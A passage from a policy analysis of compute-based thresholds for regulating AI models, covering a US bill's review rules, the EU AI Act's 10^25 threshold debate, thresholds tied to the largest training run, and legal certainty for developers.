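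Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations when the law starts, and algorithmic improvements cut that threefold a year. It would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations at the first review, two years later, and 1.2 × 10^24 at the second. The official would know that models far below the threshold had become dangerous but could only leave it at 10^26. The published review would not have to reveal the problem, because the official only has to determine whether an increase is warranted, and the answer would be no whether the threshold was right or 80 times too high.

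A mistaken increase would also be hard to undo. If the official raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26 and a dangerous model then appeared at 2 × 10^26, only Congress could lower the threshold again. The bill would bar states from regulating the same matters, so they could not cover the model themselves. Knowing this, the official might refuse increases that would otherwise make sense.

The restriction protects companies from an official who wants to expand the program, and leaves that decision to elected legislators. It would also suit a law aimed only at the leading models, since the threshold for such a law has to rise as training runs grow. But the bill defines catastrophic risk by deaths and property damage, and a model can cause these even if it is far behind the frontier. Congress could keep control and still learn when the threshold is too high if the review had to state whether a decrease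 was warranted and, if so, propose one, much as the Secretary of Energy could under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

### The EU's update debate

The Commission can raise or lower its threshold, but it has been slow to decide. In January 2025, according to MLex, a regulatory news service, France asked it to review the threshold urgently and update it by 2 August, when model providers' duties would begin. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September, and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

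In a study published that October, Erben and colleagues made the technical case for raising the threshold to 10^26. They thought that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They acknowledged that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but two other considerations favor raising it: society adapts to abilities that were once dangerous, and regulators can assess only so many models. They suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are progressing.

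*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects a median of 7 models above 10^26 at the end of 2025, 24 at the end of 2026, 47 at the end of 2027 and 81 at the end of 2028. That is about 17 new models in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028, so the new threshold of 10^26 would meet the target of 10 to 20 models for about a year.

Raising it would also exempt many models. Under the same forecast, 77 models will be above 10^25 at the end of 2026, and about 53 of them would fall between the two thresholds. Some of these will be weak or old. But if algorithms have improved threefold a year, a model trained in late 2026 with 4 × 10^25 operations is equivalent to one trained with about 10^27 using 2023 methods, or roughly 50 times GPT-4's compute.

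Erben and colleagues expect abilities to spread to smaller models. They would deal with this mainly by other means and lower the compute threshold only as a last resort, noting that the Commission can still designate models below it. Their approach depends on designation working. In February 2026, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* reported on an internal document in which the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's summary of the press coverage, adds that a delegated act revising the compute threshold was tentatively scheduled for the same year. If the Commission followed this plan, it would raise the threshold before clarifying how to cover dangerous models below it.

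By April the European Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although experts and governments had asked for a change and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU simplification law that entered into force on 27 July, amended many parts of the AI Act but not Articles 51 to 55. The consolidated text of that date still contained the 10^25 presumption, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

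### Lines tied to the largest training run

A law could set its threshold relative to the largest training run to date, so that no one has to revise a number by hand. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives the example of a regulator that looks at the largest existing model every three months and applies the duties to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

| Year | Median number of new models covered | 90% interval |
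|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 | 7 to 25 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 to 29 |
| 2027 | 16 | 7 to 31 |
| 2028 | 15 | 7 to 35 |

This stability would help a regulator with a fixed staff, but it comes largely from the forecast's assumption that developers will keep dividing their compute among large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Under that assumption, more compute makes every run bigger, while the number of runs close in size to the largest stays about the same. When applied to past years, the method gave a median of nine models for both 2021 and 2022, while the database contains 19 and 16. These counts are within the forecast's wide intervals but about twice the median.

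The count can also jump when the largest run stops growing. In the forecast, the largest run of 2024 uses 3.8 × 10^25 operations, down from 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra the year before. The median count for 2024 is 31, probably because other developers had time to come within a factor of ten of the largest run.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run needs an accurate figure for that run, which outsiders often do not have. If the line is one-tenth of the largest run, Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 would put it at 5 × 10^25. If Grok 4's chips were much less efficient than that estimate implies, its total could be as low as 1.5 × 10^26, which would put the line at 1.5 × 10^25. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 could not tell which side of the line it was on. Regulators could solve this by requiring the leading developers to report their totals and then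 publishing the resulting line.

Companies could still influence a threshold tied to the largest training run. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might disclose information strategically to move it. If the threshold were one-tenth of the largest run, a developer that used 5 × 10^27 operations on a disappointing model would raise it to 5 × 10^26, and a stronger model trained with 4 × 10^26 would fall below it. Erben and colleagues suggest the threshold could instead follow the overall trend in frontier training compute, which would make any single run matter less.

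The more serious limitation is that the line follows only the largest training run. If that run grows 4.6-fold a year, a line at 5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 reaches about 5 × 10^27 in 2029. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 would be equivalent to one that took 2.7 × 10^27 in 2026, more than five times Grok 4's estimated total. It would still fall far below the line and be exempt. Since the largest run to date can never shrink, a line tied to it can only rise, like the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act.

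### Notice and legal certainty

Developers need to know the rules before they commit money to a training run, and Erben and colleagues list planning uncertainty as a drawback of changing the threshold. Training takes two to six months, so a threshold that changes twice a year can change in the middle of a run. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs.

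Legal certainty is a stronger objection to lowering a threshold than to raising one. Suppose a developer starts a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in March and the threshold changes in June. If it rises from 10^25 to 10^26, the developer loses some duties and has little reason to object. If it falls from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, the developer takes on duties that it should have met before training, such as protecting the model from theft. A threshold tied to the largest run to date rarely causes this problem because it rarely falls.

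A law could let increases in the threshold take effect immediately and apply decreases only to training runs that begin at least six months later. The FRONTIER Act instead allows only increases and requires at least 180 days' notice for them, so a company that no longer needs regulation would have to keep complying for another six months.

Applying a lower threshold only to new training runs would also answer another of Erben and colleagues' worries, that lowering it would bring in old and weak models. They think conditions based on development dates would complicate the rules considerably. It is usually simple to check when a run began, but developers now keep training the same model long after its release. A company could stay under the old rule by continuing to improve a model from before the change, unless the law treated a large enough amount of additional training as a new run.
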